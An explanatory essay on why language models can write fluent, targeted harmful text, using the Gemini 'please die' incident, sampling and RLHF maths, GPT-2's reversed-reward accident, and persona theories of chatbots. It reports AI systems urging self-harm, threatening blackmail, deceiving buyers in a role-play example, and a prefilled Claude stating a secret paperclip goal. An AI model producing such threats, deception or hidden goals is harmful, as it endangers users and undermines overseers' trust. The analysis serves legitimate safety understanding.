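# Why language models can produce specific, purposeful harmful suggestions rather than random nonsense

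## What needs to be explained?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Some of their mistakes look deliberate, in which the chatbot writes a fluent message that addresses the user and urges them towards harm. It is not obvious how a program built to predict text can do that.

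In a widely reported case from November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for coursework on old age when it replied to a quiz question with a message that began "This is for you, human. You and only you." The message called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended by asking him to die. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy said the message "seemed very direct" and scared him for more than a day. The article also reports that Google called the message one of the "non-sensical responses" that large language models sometimes give, said it violated company policy, and said the company had acted to prevent similar outputs.

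The transcript of the session, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), contains about 20 prompts, all of them coursework. Reddy asked about retirement income, scams, self-esteem, memory and the forms of elder abuse, and Gemini wrote summaries, reworked paragraphs and answered multiple-choice questions. It made at least one ordinary error. When a question asked for a type of psychological abuse, it picked the option about misusing an older person's money instead of the one about harassment and intimidation. The last prompt contained two true-or-false statements pasted from a quiz, one about children who live with their grandparents and the other about people's social networks expanding as they age. Gemini replied with the hostile message instead of an answer. In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, Reddy said that he had used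 the tool several times before without trouble and that nothing in his questions warranted the reply.

Google had a point, because the message answered neither quiz item, but it was perfectly coherent English. Five sentences in a row share one pattern (waste, burden, drain, blight, stain), which a program producing random words would not have produced. Reddy also had a point, because every sentence was grammatically addressed to him. But the message contained nothing about him, such as his name, age or subject of study, and any other human reader could have received it unchanged. His sister Sumedha, who was sitting next to him, described it slightly more carefully to CBS News as "seemingly directed to the reader".

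### Four meanings of "purposeful"

Google and the student seem to have been talking about different things. A harmful message can look purposeful because its words make sense, because they fit the reader, because they consistently point towards harm, or because the system that produced them is pursuing a goal. Each of these needs its own explanation, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

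Coherence is the easiest property to check, because anyone can read the words. Gemini's message is ten short, grammatical sentences on one subject. The report needs to explain how a program that predicts one small piece of text at a time can write ten coherent sentences. This ability has little to do with malice, since it also produced the paragraphs on retirement income earlier in the session.

A reply fits its reader if a reader with another age or another worry would have received a different reply, which can be tested by changing those details and comparing the results. Gemini's message does poorly by this standard, and may have fitted the topic better than the student. Niusha Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University, told the technology magazine Information Age that Gemini had produced content based on the theme of the conversation, "which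 was negative". The Gemini transcript lends her some support: "verbal intimidation" appears among the answer options of three quiz questions, and a passage that Reddy pasted in describes emotional abuse as insulting, humiliating or threatening. This is only a reason to suspect a link between the theme and the message, because Gemini had given ordinary answers to the same material until then.

Consistency is harder to judge, because a single message cannot establish it. All ten of Gemini's sentences serve the same purpose, yet earlier replies in the same session explained how to spot elder abuse and whom to report it to. Harmful content can also appear without any consistent purpose. In 2024, Google's AI recommended that people eat at least one small rock a day for vitamins and minerals. The advice was clear and dangerous, and it probably came from a joke. Google afterwards limited the use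 of satirical and humour sites in its health answers, as CBS News recalls. To find out whether a model tends to give harmful answers, researchers have to collect many answers and have each one judged. The misalignment rate is the share of answers judged both harmful and coherent, and the incoherence rate is the share judged to make no sense. If a model were simply broken, one would expect a high incoherence rate and no consistent purpose among the harmful answers.

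To say that a system pursues an end is to make a claim about the system itself, roughly that something inside it represents an outcome and that it selects its words because they help bring that outcome about. One would then expect it to try another route when the first is blocked, and one might hope to find the outcome represented somewhere in the network. The Gemini session offers neither kind of evidence, and the hostile message is the last thing in it, so there was no second attempt to observe. The "Unintentional" label for intent in *Incident 845*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public register of harms involving AI, is not evidence of how Gemini works, because a machine assigned it and the category describes how a risk is presented. Nobody has shown that Gemini had a motive, though the technology journalist Jowi Morales, in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, wondered, presumably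 in jest, whether it was unsettled by the material on elder abuse or tired of doing homework.

A message can make sense, suit its reader and push towards harm even if the system that wrote it has no goal. A simple program could pick a letter at random from a file of threatening letters and fill in the recipient's name and street. Every letter it produced would be coherent, personal and hostile, but the only intentions involved would be those of the people who wrote the letters and set up the program. A language model is far more flexible, but it too learns from text that people wrote for their own purposes. Toby Walsh, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that much human communication follows formulae, and that machines have become very good at producing them without deeply understanding the language of their replies. His remark explains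 how a model could produce a threat without intending one, but it does not show that no model ever has a goal, which needs separate investigation.

The distinction may matter very little to the person who receives such a message. Sumedha Reddy worried that someone alone and already considering self-harm might have read it, and the danger to that person doesn't depend on what produced the message. But the distinction matters a lot to anyone trying to prevent another one, because filtering out bad source material, changing the training and searching for hidden goals address different faults.

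### How a language model is made and run

The quiz statement that Gemini left unanswered, that social networks expand as adults age, is enough to illustrate how these systems work.

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Expand" may be a single token, while a word like "learning" more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing", an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). At every step, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

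Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens from across the internet, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. If that text includes a textbook passage about how social networks tend to shrink with age, training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal settings, to make "shrink" slightly more probable after similar words.

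A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It has learned to continue documents but has not yet been trained to answer questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small base model that treats an instruction as text to complete. Given the quiz statement, such a model could reasonably continue with the next question on the sheet. It also reproduces the patterns in its training text, including toxic ones.

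Post-training, the later stages of training, uses example answers and rewards to turn a base model into an assistant. The model should then recognise the quiz statement as something to answer, and answer it as the Assistant, one of the many personas (characters with their own traits and aims) that a model can write as. Post-training also improves capability, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains to techniques applied after the initial training. *From Tokens To Agents* also credits post-training with solving the problem of toxic output. Gemini's message is a reason to doubt that the problem is solved, since Google had "put a lot of effort" into stopping its tools from saying harmful things, as Walsh told Information Age.

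Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers could show the model the quiz statement followed by "False" and a line of explanation, along with thousands of similar pairs. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models, makes clear that the task is still to predict the next token; only the text changes. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer sometimes makes a model broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

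A reward is a score for an answer the model has already written. In the common method, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how the reward model then scores the language model's responses, and training uses those scores to adjust the language model. A reply that says "False" and explains that older people often keep fewer and closer contacts should outscore a bare "False", and an insult should score far below both. The score depends only on the text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) observes that nobody checks a model's internal states at this stage, so developers can make hostile replies rarer without learning what produced them.

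In sampling, the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities that the model assigns. Suppose that, after the quiz statement, the model assigns "False" a probability of 97 per cent, "True" 2.9 per cent, and all other tokens together 0.1 per cent (these figures are invented). The other tokens include "This", the first word of the hostile message. The program will nearly always draw "False", but it can draw a less likely token, and whatever it draws becomes part of the text that the model uses to predict the next one.

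Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text, thousands of them for every token of the quiz statement. They change with each new text, unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use.

A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of those numbers, that corresponds to a recognisable concept or trait. When a model processes the quiz statement, features for old age and exam questions might be strongly active, while a feature for hostility might be close to zero. The direction is correlated with the concept, and its label is the researcher's interpretation.

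In steering, the researcher adds the direction to the model's activations, or removes it, to see how the output changes. If adding the supposed hostility feature turns "False" into abuse, the direction can cause hostile text. If removing it from a model that already writes abuse restores a civil "False", the abuse depended on it. Neither result alone would show that the model was trying to hurt the student.

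### What nobody outside Google could check

An investigator with the exact version of Gemini that Reddy used could have replayed his last prompt thousands of times, counted the hostile replies, and searched the model's activations for what distinguished them. Outsiders had only the text of the chat. Google said in a statement on X, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, that the message appeared to be an isolated incident, that the company was disabling further sharing or continuation of the conversation, and that it was still investigating. Google appears never to have published a cause.

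People guessed at the cause. Tom's Guide reported speculation by unnamed experts that the model had misread the prompt, a content filter had failed or the training data contained an anomaly. One reader commenting on Morales's article thought the model might have been giving an example of abuse towards an elderly person and left out the quotation marks and introduction, which would fit the topic. Others suspected that the user had planted instructions. The last prompt does contain a stray "Listen" and a run of blank lines, although these could easily have come from an audio button on the quiz page. Reddy denied doing anything to provoke the reply, and Google did not answer when CBS News asked whether a user could manipulate Gemini into writing such a reply.

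The company's filings to investors added no explanation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares the annual reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed before and after the incident. Both list "harmful content" among the risks of its AI work, in the same wording. A risk statement for shareholders is an unlikely place for a technical diagnosis. Without one, the evidence for how a text predictor comes to write something like the Gemini message has to come from models that researchers have been able to rerun, retrain and examine internally.

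## Why does a text predictor produce sense rather than noise?

A trained language model draws its words by chance, but it gives nearly all of the probability to text that makes sense, so even a reply that nobody wanted is usually readable English. The best-documented cases of real gibberish from modern chatbots came from faults in the systems that run the model.

### From one token to a whole reply

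Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word in the textbook was "shrink" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probabilities of all the tokens must add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to tokens nobody would write there leaves less for the tokens people do write. Reducing the average loss over trillions of tokens therefore lowers the probability the model gives to noise.

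The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a reply of 20 tokens:

P(x₁ … x₂₀) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x₂₀ | x₁ … x₁₉)

If a program picks each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 100,000, and we generously assume that 1,000 of those tokens would be acceptable at each position, then each pick has a 1% chance of being acceptable. The chance that all the tokens in a 20-token reply are acceptable is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A program that had written a billion such replies every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have produced one that made sense.

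For a trained model, real measurements exist. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released that year. They measured its perplexity on web text written by people. Perplexity is the loss turned back into a number of options, and a perplexity of 12 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were picking among 12 equally likely tokens. The figure for human text was 12.38. Twenty tokens at that rate have a joint probability of about 10⁻²², which is still minute, but about 10⁷⁸ times larger than under the uniform draw. (GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the comparison is a rough one.)

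A model can be expected to write sensible replies even if each one has a probability of only 10⁻²², because there are a great many sensible replies and their probabilities add up. How often a reply makes sense throughout depends on the share of probability that falls on acceptable tokens at each step. Long replies need a very high share, because the risk of an unacceptable token accumulates with every step. If the share is 99.9 per cent, a 20-token reply makes sense throughout about 98 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent, the figure falls to 82 per cent for 20 tokens and 13 per cent for 200.

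### Shannon's approximations to English

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed by hand that randomly generated text begins to make sense as the process takes more context into account. His *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) contains six samples of artificial English, each made by drawing letters or words at random under a different rule.

| What each draw took into account | Part of the sample |
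|---|---|
| Nothing (26 letters and the space equally likely) | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| How common each letter is | RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL NBNESEBYA |
| The preceding letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| The preceding two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| How common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
| The preceding word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

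Shannon made the third sample using only a book. He opened it at random and noted a letter, then opened it at another page, read until he met the same letter, and noted the one that followed. He repeated this until he had a line of text, and used a similar procedure for the later samples in the table. He observed that the results stay coherent over about twice the range that the rule takes into account. The last rule takes only the previous word into account, yet it produced a run of ten words that Shannon considered "not at all unreasonable". The run describes an attack on an English writer, although the procedure involved no hostility toward English writers.

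Shannon stopped at pairs of words because counting triples would have taken enormous labour. Counting doesn't scale well for computers either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples, and most of the triples will never appear in any training text. A neural network calculates probabilities from all the text it has been given instead of looking them up in a table, so it can produce them for a sequence that nobody has written before. The five consecutive sentences in the Gemini message that share one pattern depend on this use of earlier text, since a process that used only the previous word could not have kept the pattern going.

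Text that makes sense can still be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the pretraining objective leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur everywhere, but a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training data once or never. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will still state them in fluent English, because fluency comes from the parts of language that repeat. The same reasoning suggests that fluency is weak evidence of care or intention behind a harmful sentence.

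### How the draw affects the text

The rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities also matters. In the early years, a bad rule could make a good model write rubbish. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and tried several rules.

Always looking for the most probable continuation tends to make a language model repeat itself. When Holtzman and colleagues used beam search, a method that keeps several candidate continuations and favours those with the highest overall probability, GPT-2 wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. When the model instead took the most probable token at every step, 74 per cent of passages ended in a repetitive loop, compared with 0.28 per cent for human writing. Each time a phrase appeared, the model gave it a higher probability of appearing again. People rarely choose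 the most predictable word for long, perhaps because there is little point in telling readers what they already expect.

Drawing from the full list of probabilities produced the opposite failure. The unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", and a made-up professor talked about lunch. The cause was what the paper calls the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that one is drawn now and then. Since each drawn token feeds into the next prediction, one odd token makes more odd tokens likely to follow. Text drawn this way had a perplexity of 22.73, far above the 12.38 of human text.

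Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, now often called top-p sampling. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 95 per cent, and draws only from that group. Text generated this way had a perplexity of 13.13, close to that of human writing. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could truly occur at that point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that Claude typically uses a top-p threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 "to avoid nonsensical outputs".

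A cut-off like this is good at removing noise but not harm. In the invented quiz example, "False" and "True" together had 99.9 per cent of the probability, so a threshold of 0.99 would exclude "This" and every other opening. But that threshold can never discard more than 1 per cent of the probability at any step, so a token with a probability of 2 per cent always survives. Suppose that a reply becomes hostile through three such tokens, and that everything else in it is almost certain to follow. The reply would appear about eight times in every million, even though none of its tokens was rare enough for the cut-off to remove. Nobody outside Google can say whether Gemini's message arose this way, but ordinary sampling would not have prevented it.

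### What real nonsense looks like

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to write gibberish. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported that its responses contained nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. In an example from Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind and No One Seems to Know Why* (2024), the chatbot wrote "glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type", then mentioned the jazz pianist Bill Evans and repeated "Happy listening!" without stopping.

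A model handles tokens as numbers. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the nonsense to a bug in the step where the system picks those numbers, introduced by a change meant to improve the service. On certain configurations of graphics processors, the low-level routines that do the calculations returned incorrect results, so the numbers were slightly wrong and the words made no sense. OpenAI found the problem within minutes of opening its investigation, and the service was back to normal in less than eight hours. Even the broken question keeps some of the structure of an English sentence, with "your", "to" and "over a" in plausible places and nonsense between them.

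Anthropic had comparable trouble in August and September 2025, when three bugs overlapped. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another, a faulty configuration, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The third involved the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's specialised chips. Under some conditions, it returned completely wrong results when searching for the most probable tokens, and could leave out the most probable one. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

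Anthropic took weeks to sort this out, and says one reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. GPT-2, in 2019, tended to drift further off course after an odd token. A stronger model can apparently produce a stray Thai greeting and then continue with the answer, presumably because the rest of the conversation still makes a sensible continuation likely. This makes it harder to attribute a hostile message to one unlucky draw, since the model has many chances to return to the subject afterwards.

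Neither company's account of these faults mentions threats or harmful advice. Damage to the calculations spreads probability over unrelated tokens that don't fit, and there is no reason for them to form an argument for self-harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports this with interventions inside the network, where steering randomly chosen features almost never produced answers that were both harmful and coherent. This kind of nonsense differs from the "error-incoherence" of *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts. If Gemini had suffered a fault like ChatGPT's, we would expect mangled words somewhere in its message, and there are none.

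### Fluency and direction

If a fluent model is pushed towards harm, the cause must be something other than faulty arithmetic. Training with rewards shows most clearly how this can happen, because its standard formula has one term that keeps the text fluent and another that sets the direction in which the model is pushed.

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. The reward model learned from people's choices of the best of four continuations. Training then raised GPT-2's score, but with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

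R(y) = r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

Here y is a reply, r(y) is its reward, ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gave it, and π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives it. β sets the weight of the penalty. If the model in training makes a reply far more probable than the original model did, the logarithm is large and the reply's score falls. Researchers call this the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over the replies of the model in training. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

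It is possible to work out where this training would end if it succeeded completely. At the optimum, R must be the same for every reply. If one reply had a higher R than another, the model could still improve its average by shifting a little probability from the lower to the higher. Setting R equal to a constant and solving for π gives:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

The sign ∝ means that one divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The tuned model takes the original probability of each reply and multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets this as an update on evidence, with the original model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the same formula with the dividing constant written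 in. Real training only approximates this formula. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their models and the optimum after two million practice continuations, although longer training closed most of it.

To see what the formula does, suppose a model can give three replies to a worried user: a helpful one with a starting probability of 0.99, a harmful one with 0.01, and a piece of gibberish with 10⁻¹². The intended rewards are +1 for the helpful reply, −1 for the harmful one and 0 for the gibberish. Reversing the signs gives the harmful reply +1 and the helpful one −1, while the gibberish stays at 0. If β is 0.25, the formula then multiplies the harmful reply's probability by exp(4), or about 54.6, and the helpful reply's by about 0.018. The gibberish's probability doesn't change until the final division.

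| Reply | Starting probability | After training with the intended reward | After training with the reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.99 | 0.999997 | 0.032 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.968 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Reversing the reward raises the probability of the harmful reply from 1 per cent to about 97 per cent, but the model remains as fluent as before, with the probability of gibberish still around two in a trillion. Gibberish would need a reward of nearly 6.8 to become as likely as the harmful reply, on a scale where the other two replies score +1 and −1.

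This result depends on the penalty. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gave the gibberish a score of 2, twice that of the harmful reply. With β at 0.25 the gibberish would still be extremely rare, but with β below about 0.043 it would become more likely than the harmful reply. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty entirely and replaced the human judges with an automatic score for cheerfulness, based on Amazon reviews. The model stopped writing coherent English. It continued a tender passage about a woman's love for a man with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The two continuations they printed for that passage were identical, which fits Korbak and Perez's finding that maximising reward alone makes a model's range of outputs collapse.

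With the penalty in place, changing the direction of the model's text took surprisingly little data. GPT-2 had learned its English from 40 gigabytes of web text, but after tuning on only five thousand human comparisons, judges preferred the tuned model's cheerful continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time. In one passage, three people walk up to a constable at a police station. Somebody at the station smiles in all three continuations printed from the tuned model, but in none of the three from the original. For this task the researchers allowed an average log ratio of 10 over a continuation of 24 tokens, which is equivalent to making each token about 1.5 times as probable as before. Changes that small can alter the mood of a whole passage without making any single word look out of place.

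### The night GPT-2 learned from a reversed reward

The reversal in the example once happened by accident. The OpenAI team introduced a bug while reorganising its code that flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. The model had learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues considered the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

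They add that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, and that GPT-2 remained fluent because the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This is puzzling at first, since a reversed penalty ought to pay the model for abandoning normal English. The account makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole score R, penalty included. Writing k for the logarithm in the penalty, the steps would be:

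- Intended score: r − βk
- Whole score reversed: −r + βk
- Penalty reversed as well: −r − βk

The second line rewards departures from normal text, which explains why a reversed score usually ends in gibberish. In the third line, the penalty has changed sign twice and is back to normal, so the model still had to stay close to ordinary English and only the human judgement was reversed. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video, reconstructs the error in the same way. It suggests that a single deleted minus sign could have caused it, but acknowledges that OpenAI never released the exact details. OpenAI's own summary, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), agrees that the model pursued negative sentiment "while preserving natural language".

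The content was specific because the human judges had specific instructions. They were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, and never to choose one even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore learned in detail what people rejected, and the reversed sign made that the goal of training. The careful instructions made the bad output worse, in that it more closely matched what the judges had ruled out.

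The episode is limited evidence because it is a short account of an accident, with no published samples from the faulty model and no count of how often its text made sense. The output was obscene rather than persuasive, and nothing suggests that it was tailored to a particular reader. The episode also differs from the Gemini case, because a reversed reward should spoil nearly every reply, while Gemini had answered a long series of coursework prompts normally before its last message. Still, it shows that a text predictor can become thoroughly and specifically bad without becoming less fluent, and without anyone intending it.

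The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a reply that starts at zero stays at zero however high its reward. GPT-2 could turn to explicit text in one night only because training on web pages and books had already given such text some probability.

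## How does text prediction teach a model to write with a harmful aim?

The text that models learn from includes threats, fraudulent sales pitches and cruel letters. The people who wrote these wanted something from their readers. To predict their words well, a model has to capture some of what they wanted.

### Predicting the writer

Suppose an email begins by telling a customer that her bank has suspended her account. The next sentence may ask her to call the number on her card if the bank wrote the email, but it probably asks for her password if a fraudster did. The greeting, spelling and urgency of the tone help show who is writing, so a model that uses these clues will have a lower loss than one that ignores them. This is true even if nobody labels the emails as honest or fraudulent.

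In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a writer's words as expressing an intention to communicate something, which the writer forms from beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. A model is trained only on the words, but Andreas claims that, in learning to predict them, models sometimes form partial and approximate representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence what the models write.

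Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believed everything. Most of the generated articles were therefore consistent with a single set of beliefs, although the articles as a whole were not. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article.

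That is about the best possible score, which is 47 out of 48, or 97.9 per cent, if the two sets of statements don't overlap and each token is one statement. A third of the authors believe everything, and one time in 16 such an author will produce five statements in a row from the same set by chance, making the best guess wrong. Andreas could also choose which type of author the network imitated. When he started it from the average internal state for A articles, 89 per cent of its output was of the A type.

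One can write the underlying reasoning as a sum over possible writers:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next word | writer, text)

One way to predict how a text continues is to average the predictions for each kind of writer, giving more weight to the kinds more likely to have written the text so far. A language model doesn't have this formula built in, but a model that predicts well must come close to the same results.

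In a chat, the text so far includes the chatbot's own words. Suppose that after a long run of coursework, the odds that a hostile writer is behind the replies are one to a million. Suppose also that a hostile writer is a thousand times as likely as a helpful one to produce an insulting sentence (both figures are invented). After one insulting sentence the odds rise to one to a thousand, after two they are even, and after three they are a thousand to one in favour of the hostile writer. A few improbable sentences could make the rest of a message like Gemini's very probable, though this calculation doesn't explain where the first insult came from. A stray Thai word is poor evidence about anyone's aims, which may be partly why Claude could usually carry on after one.

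Some evidence suggests that models trained on real text do something similar. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers could control whether the network wrote praise or complaint by fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value.

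A study by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, which Andreas also discusses, is closer to the case of harmful advice. They collected questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. It answered 58 per cent truthfully when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought about them carefully, and less than 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the difference presumably came from the sort of author each prompt implied.

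### Characters and the program that plays them

A model that can represent many writers is distinct from the writer it currently represents, though the two are easy to confuse. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the pseudonym janus, calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to rocks and to people with opposite goals, and do not favor either side.

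The essay's main claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows from assuming that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal and that agents are in principle predictable. If the thesis is right, better prediction will let a model write competent villains where a weaker model could write only clumsy ones, and it won't make the characters kinder. The villain may still fail, because the model has learned from stories in which villains often do.

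Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. A simple chatbot consists of a base model and a hidden opening text that introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, for example as a friendly and helpful assistant. The model then writes what that speaker would plausibly say. Each later exchange adds to the description and may override it, so a user can lead the chatbot into a different role, deliberately or without noticing. The available roles come from the novels, screenplays, interviews and news reports in the training text. Shanahan and colleagues interpret the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, when it reportedly threatened users with blackmail, as this kind of role play.

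Unlike most actors, a chatbot does not know its part before it starts. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to "think of" an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply several times, it will sometimes name different objects, each consistent with all its earlier answers, because it had never chosen one. By the same reasoning, a reply can end with a clear harmful aim without having begun with one.

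A thought experiment illustrates how role play could produce harm tailored to its victim. Someone prompts a base model to sell cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the model has to mislead A about the age and B about the mileage. The only person who wanted to cheat anyone would be the one who wrote the prompt. An investigator can distinguish this deception from ordinary errors by playing A in one conversation and B in another, because the dishonest dealer's answers change with what the buyer knows. A model that is making things up gives widely varying answers when someone regenerates its reply, and a model with a wrong fact in its weights gives everyone the same wrong answer.

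Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath. They don't find this very reassuring, because a user who sends real money to a real account loses it even if the chatbot was only playing the part of a dealer. They also restrict their argument to base models and say it is unclear how well it holds after fine-tuning.

Three researchers at Anthropic have since extended it to finished assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make two claims:

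1. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, and people who use a chatbot are mainly dealing with that persona.

A story completed by a Claude base model illustrates the first claim. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, and doesn't know that he has been after the same job for months. Continuing from the point where she asks him, the model has David hesitate between friendship and ambition, then write a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. To write this, a model needs some representation of what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and how faint praise can damage someone. The harm is specific to Linda, and nobody had trained the model to harm job applicants.

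Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and nothing in Claude's post-training would plausibly have encouraged this goal. The researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, but the model apparently took the goal itself from what people have written about AIs. Other evidence of pretraining's influence comes from inside networks, where a feature linked to harmful answers also activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text.

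Assistants do some things that seem unlike any persona, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the underlying model, much as a novelist who has the boiling point of water wrong will pass the error on to a character who is a chemist. They may well be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behaviour supports it and strange behaviour can be explained as the model playing the persona badly. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and leave open whether some agency lies outside the persona.

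Evidence also suggests that post-training does more than pick a character. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compares base models with versions trained on human feedback and finds that the trained versions are consistently worse at predicting text, even text of the kind they learned to imitate. Further training on ordinary prediction did not return them to the base models' level. This is consistent with the persona account, since a model that has settled into one character might well predict other writers less accurately. But it means we cannot assume that everything an assistant writes is a prediction of what some human author would have written.

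### The objection from communicative intent

Some researchers reject the idea that a language model means anything by what it writes. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". On this view, a chatbot's threat has the form of a threat without the usual intention behind it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, makes a related criticism. Andreas cites it among works that attribute the lack of communicative intent to training text written by unreliable authors who share no coherent viewpoint.

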